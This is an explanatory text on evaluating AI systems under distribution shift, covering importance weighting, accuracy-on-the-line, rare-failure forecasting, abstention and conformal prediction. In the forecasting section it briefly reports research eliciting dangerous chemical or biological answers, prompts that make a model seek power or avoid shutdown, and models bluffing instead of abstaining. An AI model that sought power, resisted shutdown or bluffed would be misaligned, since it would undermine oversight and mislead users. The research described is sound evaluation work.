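The games may also have become more familiar to the models. The final test games are not public, but after March every developer knew what kind of game to expect and could train models on similar ones. The scores alone can't show how much of the improvement came from that training and how much from a better general ability to learn.

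### Robots and moved objects

Testers can change a robot's surroundings directly. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 policies (trained programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements) on simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It makes some changes before the robot starts and others while the robot is working. The table gives success rates for four of the policies.

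| Policy | No change | Moved objects, blocked paths and similar | New colours, clutter, hidden targets and similar | Average, changes before the start | Average, changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 44.1% | 82.0% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 60.7% | 83.9% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 43.8% | 84.7% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 52.2% | 86.1% | 68.7% | 81.8% |

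The two middle columns cover changes made before the task began. Moving objects hurt performance much more than changing how they looked. Some policies reached for the place where an object had usually been during training, and made the same grasping movement even when the object was gone. This looks like the shortcut used by the network that sorted stars and moons by location, although *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that these observations don't prove the policies had memorised the tasks.

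A small amount of training helped much more with some changes than with others. The researchers gave π0.5 ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks with altered conditions, then tested it on different tasks. Its success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with blocked paths, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with altered camera settings. After that training, π0.5 was familiar with these kinds of change, so a tester would need new kinds to find out how it handles unfamiliar conditions.

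Success rates fell most when two changes were combined. Five policies succeeded at least 86% of the time when objects had a new colour and at least 69% of the time under one other change, but only 9% to 13% of the time under both. If the failures from each change had just added up, the policies would still have succeeded about 59% of the time or more. However, there were eight test tasks, and all five policies scored close to one in eight, so the combination may have made most of the tasks impossible. That would be a fault in the test. Before treating these rates as the policies' limit, someone should check that a person steering the robot by hand can still complete all eight tasks.

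## Predicting performance in a place where it has not been tested

An insurer may have to decide whether to use its assistant in a new region or storm season before handlers have reviewed any claims from it. Tests on held-out groups show how far performance can fall in a new setting, but they don't give a figure for that region or season. To estimate that figure from old results, the insurer has to assume that something stays the same between the old setting and the new one.

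### Reweighting the old test

Suppose the mix of cases changes but the error rate on each kind of case does not. The tester can then reuse her old results and count some cases more heavily than others, which statisticians call importance weighting. The weight of a case *x* is

*w*(*x*) = P_new(*x*)/P_old(*x*),

or how common it will be in the new setting divided by how common it was in the test.

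Flood claims made up 5% of the insurer's test and will make up 40% of claims in storm season, so each flood claim gets a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8. Every other claim gets a weight of 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. The 6 flood errors then count as 48 and the 19 other errors as about 12. That makes 60 errors in 2,000 claims, so the predicted error rate for storm season is 3.0%.

This prediction is much less certain than one from 2,000 equally weighted claims, because it depends heavily on 100 of them. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted claims would be as informative:

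(Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*² = 2,000²/(100 × 8² + 1,900 × 0.63²) ≈ 559.

Even the formula's 559 is too high here, because the formula takes account of the weights but not of where the errors are, and flood claims have both the largest weight and the highest error rate. The standard error of the 3.0% estimate is about one percentage point, roughly what 300 random storm-season claims would give. The 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 4.9%, so the old test alone can't show that the assistant will exceed its 2% tolerance. The fresh sample of 300 flood claims, of which the assistant got 18 wrong, narrows the interval to 2.1% to 4.3%, if the error rate on other claims is exactly 1%. A tester who knows which cases will become more common should collect extra examples of them in advance.

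A kind of claim that was absent from the test can't be reweighted, because calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. Suppose 5% of claims in a new region are for landslides and the test had none. If the assistant keeps its 1.25% error rate on the other 95%, its overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.2%, if it gets every landslide claim right, to 6.2%, if it gets them all wrong.

The assumption can also fail within a kind of claim. Storm victims may send blurred photos from a shelter, and the assistant may misread more of their flood claims than of those in the test. The tester could divide flood claims into finer groups, but each would contain fewer claims. Or she could train a classifier to tell old claims from new ones, using equal numbers of each. Each old claim then gets a weight of *q*/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the classifier's probability that the claim is new. She doesn't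 need to know the correct decisions on the new claims to do this. But if the classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly, hardly any old claims resemble the new ones, and the effective sample size becomes very small.

### A guarantee with one unknown term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how bad the error rate in a new setting can be. Their result covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to pay a claim, and applies to any rule *h* in the set of rules that training could produce:

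error_new(*h*) ≤ error_old(*h*) + ½*d* + λ.

- **error_old(*h*)** is the rule's error rate in the old setting, which an ordinary test estimates.
- **½*d*** measures how different the two settings look to rules of this kind. For any two rules in the set, the tester compares how often they disagree in the old setting and in the new one. The term is the largest such gap for any pair. Estimating it takes examples from both settings but no correct answers.
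- **λ** is the lowest total of old and new error that any single rule in the set could achieve. It is small if one rule works well in both places.

The proof compares *h* with the rule that achieves λ, called the best joint rule. In the new setting, *h* can be wrong only where the best joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½*d* more often there than in the old setting. In the old setting, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding ½*d* to these error rates gives the three terms.

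λ includes errors in the new setting, so calculating it requires correct answers from that setting. Suppose the insurer stops covering burst pipes, which are 10% of its claims, and its assistant still applies the old policy. Customers send the same claims as before, so *d* is zero, and the first term is still 1.25%. But any rule that was right about a burst pipe before is now wrong, so λ is at least 10%. The insurer would see nothing unusual in the claims. The same obstacle arises in Zhao's two worlds, which have identical data but opposite right answers.

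We can often reasonably assume that λ is small. If handlers in both regions follow the same manual and rarely make mistakes, a single rule probably works well in both, though the training method must also be able to produce it.

Even with λ at zero, the bound can be too loose to use. In storm season the share of floods rises by 35 percentage points. If the set contains two rules that disagree on every flood claim and on nothing else, ½*d* is at least 35 points and the bound is at least 36.25%, compared with the reweighted prediction of 3.0%. For a large neural network, which can represent very many rules, ½*d* is likely to be close to its maximum of 100 points whenever the two settings are easy to tell apart.

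### Accuracy on the line

Performance in new settings is often more regular than this theory suggests. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on unfamiliar data. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the points in many cases lay close to a straight line, so models that did better on the familiar data also did better on the unfamiliar data. The pattern held for several sets of everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures, and across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

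A model can be exactly on a line like this and still lose accuracy. It might score 90% in the old setting and 70% in the new one. To draw the line, the insurer needs correct answers in the new setting so that it can score a few older models there. It can then use the line to predict how accurate a model will be in the new setting when it has tested that model only in the old one.

The relationship was also weaker in some cases, including certain artificial image corruptions and the tumour slides from a new hospital. A line based on old accuracy can't distinguish between models with the same old score, such as the fifty copies of ResNet-50 that performed differently on pixelated images.

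### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes how to find the line using only unlabelled data. The tester runs several neural networks on examples from both settings and records how often each pair gives the same answer. When accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs tends to follow one with almost the same slope and intercept. She can therefore fit the agreement line without knowing the correct answers and use it as an estimate of the accuracy line.

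This invented example leaves out the rescaling. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of old cases and 80% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 65%. The line through these points is new = 1.5 × old − 55. A model with 94% accuracy in the old setting should score about 86% in the new one.

The method depends on the models making different mistakes. If all the models have learned to recognise the hospital from a metal token on the scan, they may agree at a new hospital and all be wrong. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found this kind of failure. Agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly when the data offered no shortcuts. With shortcuts, both relationships bent into a moon shape and agreement was higher than accuracy, so a tester relying on agreement would have overestimated accuracy.

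Accuracy can even fall in the new setting as it rises in the old one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed that wrong labels in the training data can cause this when the inputs also contain irrelevant features. They proved the effect for a simple linear classifier. To fit a mislabelled case, a model has to use details that have nothing to do with the right answer, and relying on those details may cause errors elsewhere. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports such reversals in real datasets.

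### When the average hides a reversal

The most serious challenge to the line concerns what goes into each point. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the pattern is often a product of averaging over very different cases. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Old setting | New setting, group A (80% of cases) | New setting, group B (20% of cases) | New setting, all cases |
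|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| Model 2 | 90% | 85% | 50% | 78% |

Model 2 is better in the old setting and better overall in the new one, as the line predicts, but it is worse for group B. A hospital or insurer that chose it for its average accuracy would leave group B worse off.

Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect to find such groups. They trained thousands of models on data from one setting, ran them on data from another, and searched for cases that the best models in the first setting tended to get wrong. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, the researchers separated out the cases that models most often got wrong, to avoid confusing a harmful shortcut with a case that is simply hard. In widely used benchmarks, they found subsets where the usual relationship between performance in the two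 settings did not hold.

Some of these subsets could be flukes, as in any search through many groups, but their members had something recognisable in common, which makes that less likely. Testers should still check each subset on models that were not used to select it.

A companion paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argues that many benchmarks show the line because they leave out the shifts that would break it. If the metal token is as informative in the test hospitals as in the training ones, a model that relies on the token will do well in both. The line would then reflect which benchmarks researchers built, so a deployer would have no reason to expect it in a new hospital.

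The original correlations are real and help in choosing which of several models to try first. They are a weak basis for approving a system, especially one with a tolerance of 2%, because an estimate two points too optimistic could make a clear failure look like a pass. If the insurer's handlers instead reviewed 300 claims from the new region, the result would not depend on a fitted line.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

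A deployer may want to predict whether a language model will succeed at a task it has not been tested on. Average accuracy is little help, because it depends on how hard the test was. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) instead rates every question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of broad fields, such as the natural sciences. The last two measure how long a task takes and how unusual it is, since a model may have memorised a common one. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess.

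Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, with a written description and three example questions at every level. The levels are meant to be tenfold steps, so about one person in 10 could answer a level 2 question and one in 100 a level 3 question. This spacing is a rule of thumb. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to replace it with estimates of *p*, the share of the world's population that would succeed, and sets the level at −log(*p*) in a chosen base. It starts from people's recorded results and uses a language model to adjust them to the world population, so the new levels depend on the model's adjustments.

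Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its agreement with human raters averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The human raters were five of the paper's authors, who had settled their larger disagreements by discussion before the comparison.

To produce a model's ability profile, the researchers run it on all the questions and then take one scale at a time:

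1. At each level, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher.
2. They calculate the model's success rate on those questions.
3. They fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates.
4. They record the level at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability on that scale.

Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It averaged 62% on the questions used to measure that ability. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower its average to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change.

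The profiles can explain results that look contradictory. A small DeepSeek reasoning model got 90.5% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question needs levels 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, while hard OlymMATH questions need 4 or even 5 on some of them. The same model got only 59.1% on the science questions in GPQA, which require less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH problems but much more scientific knowledge.

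As with a 50% time horizon, a deployer who tolerates a 2% failure rate has to keep tasks well below the level recorded as the model's ability. Ability estimates above 5 are especially uncertain because the battery has few good questions at the top level, and because the fitting procedure adds an artificial point at level 20, with a success rate of zero, and gives it half the total weight.

### How well the demands predict success

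For predictions about single questions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate program for each language model. It is a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. It takes a question's 18 demand levels and its guessability and returns the probability that the language model will answer correctly. They tested it on 15 language models, with these average results:

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
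|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 1 point |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

The program's AUROC of 0.75 means that, three times out of four, it ranks a question the model will get right above one the model will get wrong. Average accuracy would score 0.5 because it is the same for every question. A language model fine-tuned to make predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped much more on new benchmarks. It also took about 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop.

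The 0.75 is an average over reasoning models and others. In the preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that AUROC on new benchmarks fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for the reasoning models but by only 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Today's leading models reason at length, so the larger fall is probably the better guide to them. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly. Newer models would fail even fewer, leaving less evidence of their limits.

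Zhou and colleagues think most of the loss arises because their benchmarks have too few very hard questions and cover some combinations of demands poorly. They suggest that better coverage could make predictions for new tasks as good as those for familiar ones, but they haven't tested this. They also left out questions on which two automatic graders disagreed, and tasks with long answers or several valid ones. Many real tasks are like that, and the predictions may be worse for them.

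The insurer couldn't train such a program on its own results, because 25 errors are far too few to learn from. An average gap of four points would also be twice its tolerance. But it could have a language model rate the demands of claims from the new region and of the 2,000 test claims, then compare the ratings. If many new claims need more legal knowledge than any claim in the test, the test gives little evidence of how well the system will perform on them, and handlers should review those first.

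### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failures are so rare that an ordinary-sized test will probably miss them, but they will occur once millions of people use the system. If each request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, 100,000 requests have a 63% chance of producing at least one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict such failures from small tests.

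A language model may refuse a request in almost every run and still have a small chance of producing the forbidden answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability. Two requests that have produced only refusals can have very different elicitation probabilities, say one in a million and one in a hundred, but a count of forbidden answers is zero for both.

Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. The method therefore estimates how the highest probability grows as the number of requests increases. It converts each probability *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory says that for many distributions the share of requests scoring above ψ, written *S*(*ψ*), follows a simple law at the top end:

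log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. The highest score to expect among *n* requests is roughly the score that a fraction 1/*n* of requests exceed, so they set *S* = 1/*n*. This gives ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, which they convert back into a probability.

Every tenfold increase in requests shrinks −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line gives the worst of 100 requests a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the worst of 10,000 should have a probability of about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would almost certainly have found nothing.

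Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They mostly measured the probability of one specified harmful sentence, which takes little computation for anyone with access to the model's word probabilities. The forecasts missed the true worst-case probability by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the top ten, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

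Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error above covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

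The researchers ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, generating at least 100 answers to each request and checking for a word that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 17 percentage points on average, and correctly predicted whether it would pass 50% three times out of four. In another experiment, they varied the standing instructions that developers give a model to find ones that would make it choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. The average error was 5 points, but it rose to 14 when no instruction in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need the forecast. This experiment used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it writes its own answers.

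The method assumes that requests during deployment come from the same distribution as the test requests. People trying to misuse a model adapt to its refusals, so their later attempts may be more effective than anything in the sample. The forecasts also covered at most three orders of magnitude, from hundreds of requests to about 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to extend to billions, but nobody has checked this, and ten points are weak evidence for such a long extrapolation.

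The insurer could use this approach to check its tolerance for data releases, 1 in 100,000, which would otherwise take about 300,000 trials without a release. It could collect 1,000 past messages in which customers asked about someone else's claim, and run each one 100 times. That is still 100,000 runs, and a message with a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing data would produce no release in about 90% of sets of 100 runs. The insurer could save runs by stopping early on messages that look harmless and concentrating on those that have already produced a release. The forecast would cover customers who write as past customers did, but not a thief who keeps rewording a request until it works.

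## Making the system recognise its own limits

A forecast gives the insurer one error rate for a whole region or season. Once the assistant is running, the insurer can also sort claims one at a time, letting the assistant decide those it will probably get right and sending the others to a handler. This is called abstention, and it needs a score that separates claims the assistant will probably get right from the rest. Many scores do this well on familiar claims but less well when the claims change, which is when the insurer most needs them.

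### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers designed many of these scores to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Two of the best known need only a classifier trained on familiar data. Maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, is the probability that the classifier gives to its preferred answer:

*s*(*x*) = max P(*c*|*x*), taken over all possible answers *c*.

If the assistant gives "pay" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3, the score is 0.7. A low score suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

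Mahalanobis distance uses the classifier's features, the list of numbers *f*(*x*) that it computes just before its final layer. The tester records the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features spread out and vary together. The score is

*s*(*x*) = −min (*f*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ_c), again over all *c*.

The score is the negative of the squared distance from the input to the nearest class average, measured in units of the usual spread. If a single feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an input at 16 is three standard deviations away and scores −9.

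Both scores face a theoretical objection and a practical one. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that in several settings no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. A detector learns from familiar data but has to work on unfamiliar data of any kind. If some claims from a new region look exactly like old ones, for example, no detector can accept the old claims and reject the new. Fang and colleagues add that some conditions of their proofs may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, which lets the amount of data needed vary from problem to problem. This is less useful to a deployer, because she may not know which problem she has and therefore how much data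 she needs.

The practical objection is that neither score establishes that an input came from a different distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a low maximum probability shows uncertainty about which known label to choose, and a large Mahalanobis distance shows that the input's features are far from those in training. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high probability if the aeroplane has the features the classifier uses to tell dogs from cats.

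Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network hadn't been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. They also tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, scores based on the classifiers' outputs also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Photographs from the same source as the training data were also sometimes mistaken for unfamiliar ones, because the classifiers were less confident when a photograph contained several objects.

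The usual fixes help only partly. Training a classifier to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved its detection of most new kinds of object, but lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10%. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines and an extra "anything else" class, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice. Results improved slowly as models got larger.

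Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not show a deployer which cases the system will get wrong. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, note that an unusual observation can be harmless to a robot, while a familiar one can come just before a failure. Likewise, a claim typed entirely in capitals may be unlike anything in the test and still be easy for the assistant. The assistant has seen plenty of claims about water coming up through a drain, but it wrongly refuses them.

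### Predicting failure directly

A score can instead be designed to rank the system's right answers above its wrong ones, whether or not the inputs are familiar. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared how well 20 scores do this, using ImageNet classifiers and 77 altered sets of images. The sets included blurred and noisy photographs, artistic renditions, and natural photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong. The table shows the average AUROC of four scores for three of the classifiers. AUROC here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

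| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance, so a deployer who used it to choose which answers people should review would have sent them correct answers more often than wrong ones. TrustScore, which compares an image's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the others, did better, but still worse than maximum softmax probability on all three.

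Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, removes the main directions in which the features vary, because maximum softmax probability already reflects most of what they reveal about the class. It then measures how far the remainder lies from correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines this distance with maximum softmax probability. A deployer can tune the combination on ordinary images, without any examples of the shift. The method was almost never worse than maximum softmax probability, but its gains in the table are less than 0.01. It also can't catch an image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

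The old baseline is therefore still a sensible starting point for a narrow classifier. At about 0.85, it ranks a wrong answer above a right one in roughly one pair out of seven. Whether that is good enough depends on how many errors remain after the system refers its least confident cases.

### Answering fewer cases

If a system answers only when its score *s*(*x*) is at least a threshold τ, its coverage is the share of cases it answers, P(*s*(*x*) ≥ τ). Its selective risk is the error rate among those cases, P(wrong | *s*(*x*) ≥ τ). Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if higher-scoring answers are more often correct.

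Suppose the insurance assistant handles 10,000 claims at its usual error rate of 1.25%, making 125 errors. The insurer refers the 1,000 claims with the lowest confidence to handlers, and these include 75 of the errors (60%). The assistant gets 50 of the other 9,000 claims wrong, so its selective risk, the error rate on the claims it decides itself, is 0.56%. Handlers review about twelve correct decisions for every error they catch.

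In storm season, the assistant would make 300 errors in 10,000 claims. If the least confident tenth again contained 60% of them, the selective risk would be 1.3%. But the assistant may be confident about the drain claims it wrongly refuses. If the referred tenth contains only 30% of the errors, 210 remain among the other 9,000 claims, and the selective risk is 2.3%. To meet the 2% tolerance, the referred tenth has to contain at least 120 of the 300 errors, or 40%. So the insurer needs to measure selective risk on flood claims as well as on the usual mix, because a threshold chosen on last summer's claims may not meet the tolerance in winter.

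### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, the system returns a set of possible answers. The method sets the threshold so that this set is mathematically guaranteed to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 98%.

The insurer could apply it to the assistant in three steps:

1. It takes 999 past claims that handlers have reviewed. For each, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the assistant gave to the right decision, so a high number means the assistant was far off.
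2. It sorts these numbers and takes the 980th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with *n* claims and an accepted miss rate of α, the cut-off is number (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new claim, it keeps every decision for which 1 minus the assistant's probability is no higher than the cut-off. If exactly one decision remains, the assistant makes it. If both "pay" and "refuse" remain, or neither does, a handler takes the claim.

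If the new claim comes from the same source as the other 999, its number is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the order. It therefore has a 98% chance of being among the lowest 980, in which case the set contains the right decision. This holds even for a poor model, which will leave both decisions in the set more often.

The 98% guarantee applies to all claims, including the referred ones, so it doesn't directly bound the selective risk, which is the error rate among the claims the assistant decides. A set containing both decisions always includes the right one, so every miss falls on the other claims. If the assistant refers half of all claims this way, an overall miss rate of 2% allows an error rate of 4% among the claims it decides.

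It also requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. As Mahato and Ren note, the guarantee may not hold if the distribution changes or if cases depend on earlier ones. Suppose the sets miss the right decision on 1.5% of ordinary claims and 11.5% of flood claims. If 5% of claims are for floods, the overall miss rate is 2.0%, as guaranteed. If 40% are for floods, it rises to 5.5%, even though the assistant and the cut-off have not changed.

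The insurer can calculate a separate cut-off for floods from its 300 reviewed flood claims, using the 295th smallest number. The 98% would then hold for flood claims however common they became, but the system would refer more claims. The 98% would again fail to hold if storm victims sent blurrier photographs than earlier flood customers did.

### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain in words, by saying that it doesn't know or asking for missing information. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models on questions that call for abstention, such as those with unknown answers, false premises or too little detail. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training models to reason at length reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science. A carefully written instruction helped, but Kirichenko and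 colleagues did not think it fixed the underlying weakness. Because these results only cover models from 2025 and earlier, a deployer should run the same kind of test on the model she plans to use.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models bluff because of the way developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. With a 10% chance, for example, it averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that bluffs will rank higher, so developers who train for benchmark scores will tend to produce models that bluff.

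One proposed remedy for guessing is to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, while a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects *p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9 points from answering, which is positive only when *p* is above 90%. The arithmetic shows that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing in current models results from that scoring. The new scoring also works only if a model's estimate of *p* is roughly right, and among recent agents calibration has improved more consistently than discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

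The insurer can use this scoring to choose between models. If a right decision earns one point, a referral earns zero and a wrong decision loses 49, deciding a claim raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 98% likely to be right.

### Signals of failure in wording and internal activity

A model's behaviour can show that a question is too hard for it even when its final answer doesn't. In *Search2Skill*, Ye, Lan and colleagues (2026) let four Qwen3 models search for outside information before answering science questions. The models searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they got wrong than on those they got right.

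*Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such signals in four open reasoning models, mainly on about 120 competition mathematics problems. The first method counts confident phrases, such as "I think that's it", and uncertain ones, such as "I'm not 100% sure", in the model's written reasoning. It flags a problem if the uncertain phrases outnumber the confident ones for too much of the reasoning. This separated solved problems from unsolved ones with about 86% accuracy, and a useful signal often appeared early in the reasoning.

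The second method trains a linear classifier to predict whether the model's answer will be right, using the model's internal activity at the last token of the question, before it has written any reasoning or answer. The classifier was 97% to 99% accurate. When the researchers used it to stop the models early, it stopped them on at least 97% of the problems they would have failed and no more than 4% of those they would have solved.

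Asking a model directly worked much worse. When GPT-oss-20B judged its own answers, it rejected 46% of the wrong ones but also 57% of the right ones. Telling the models to admit when a problem was beyond them, using an instruction adapted from AbstentionBench, had almost no effect. This does not necessarily contradict AbstentionBench, because noticing that a question has no answer is a different skill from noticing that a solvable problem is too hard.

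To check whether the classifier mostly recognises problems that look difficult, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict failure from the source of each problem, or from surface features such as length and notation. These predictions were only 56% to 72% accurate, so the internal activity holds more information than those features. But the classifier's accuracy fell to between 70% and 89% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and to between 77% and 94% on programming problems, where the wording of the reasoning was the better signal.

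Evidence that the signal carries over to new kinds of problem is weaker still. Classifiers trained on a very hard general exam flagged 90–100% of the problems that models failed in GSM8K and a mathematics competition. But Zhang and colleagues did not report how many solvable problems the classifiers also flagged for this test, and a classifier that flagged every problem would score 100%.

Few deployers could use either method on a commercial model. The first requires access to the complete reasoning, which many companies hide or summarise, and the second requires access to the model's internal activity. The insurer could ask its provider for a signal from one of these methods, then check it against the assistant's known errors on claims.

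### Warnings under a new shift

Mahato and Ren tested whether a warning signal trained under one change in conditions still works under another. They used OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot, on five simulated tasks. The robot succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with normal images, but only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activity to identify the moments shortly before a failure.

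| Change to the image | Effect on the robot | AUROC of the warning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle, used to train the signal | Success fell from 57% to 17% | 0.972 |
| Shifted camera image, not used in training | Some failures | 0.689 |
| Altered colours, not used in training | No failures | Could not be calculated |

A simpler signal, based on how much the robot's actions changed when the image changed slightly, scored 0.496 with the black rectangle, no better than guessing. The model's internal activity did contain information about coming failures, and some of it carried over to the shifted image. The robot didn't fail with the altered colours, so they couldn't be used to test a warning signal.

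Mahato and Ren trained and tested the signal on attempts with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the 0.972 doesn't measure how well it predicts new failures. They say the signal may have learned to recognise those situations. It may also respond to poor images in general. Showing that it predicts failure would require tests on new starting positions and seeds.

A high AUROC didn't make the warnings usable either. The researchers set the threshold so that only 5% of moments with normal images would score above it, and the best signal still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt. Some may have been justified, since the robot often failed with normal images too. But an operator who gets three warnings in nearly every attempt will soon ignore them.

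### Someone to take the case

A warning or referral prevents an error only if it leads to a better action. In a robot, another program can take over. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a robot to insert a USB plug while a second network checked each movement before the robot made it. This network estimates the risk of a future safety violation and how uncertain that estimate is. If either figure is too high, a recovery program steers the robot to a safer position and then hands back control. The researchers trained the recovery program beforehand on recordings of people steering the robot away from near-failures, because learning by trial and error so close to failure could have damaged the robot. Across their tests, unsafe events fell by 13% to 57% compared with an earlier method that also used a recovery program. They make no guarantee, since both networks learned from limited data.

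Most systems refer cases to people, who can handle only a limited number at once. Waymo ran into this limit when its cars all requested help during the same power cut. The insurer's staff can review 80 referred claims a day. It normally receives 500 claims a day, so referring a tenth of them means 50 reviews. Suppose the threshold that does this refers 8% of ordinary claims and 48% of flood claims. In storm season, when 475 ordinary claims and 317 flood claims arrive each day, the same threshold refers about 190, and the backlog grows by about 110 a day.

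The insurer could keep referring only the least confident tenth of claims, which would be 79 a day and just within capacity, but that policy left a selective risk of 2.3%. Unless the insurer finds more handlers, it has to choose between a queue and an error rate above its tolerance. Its existing rule of sending all of a storm's flood claims to handlers creates an even longer queue.

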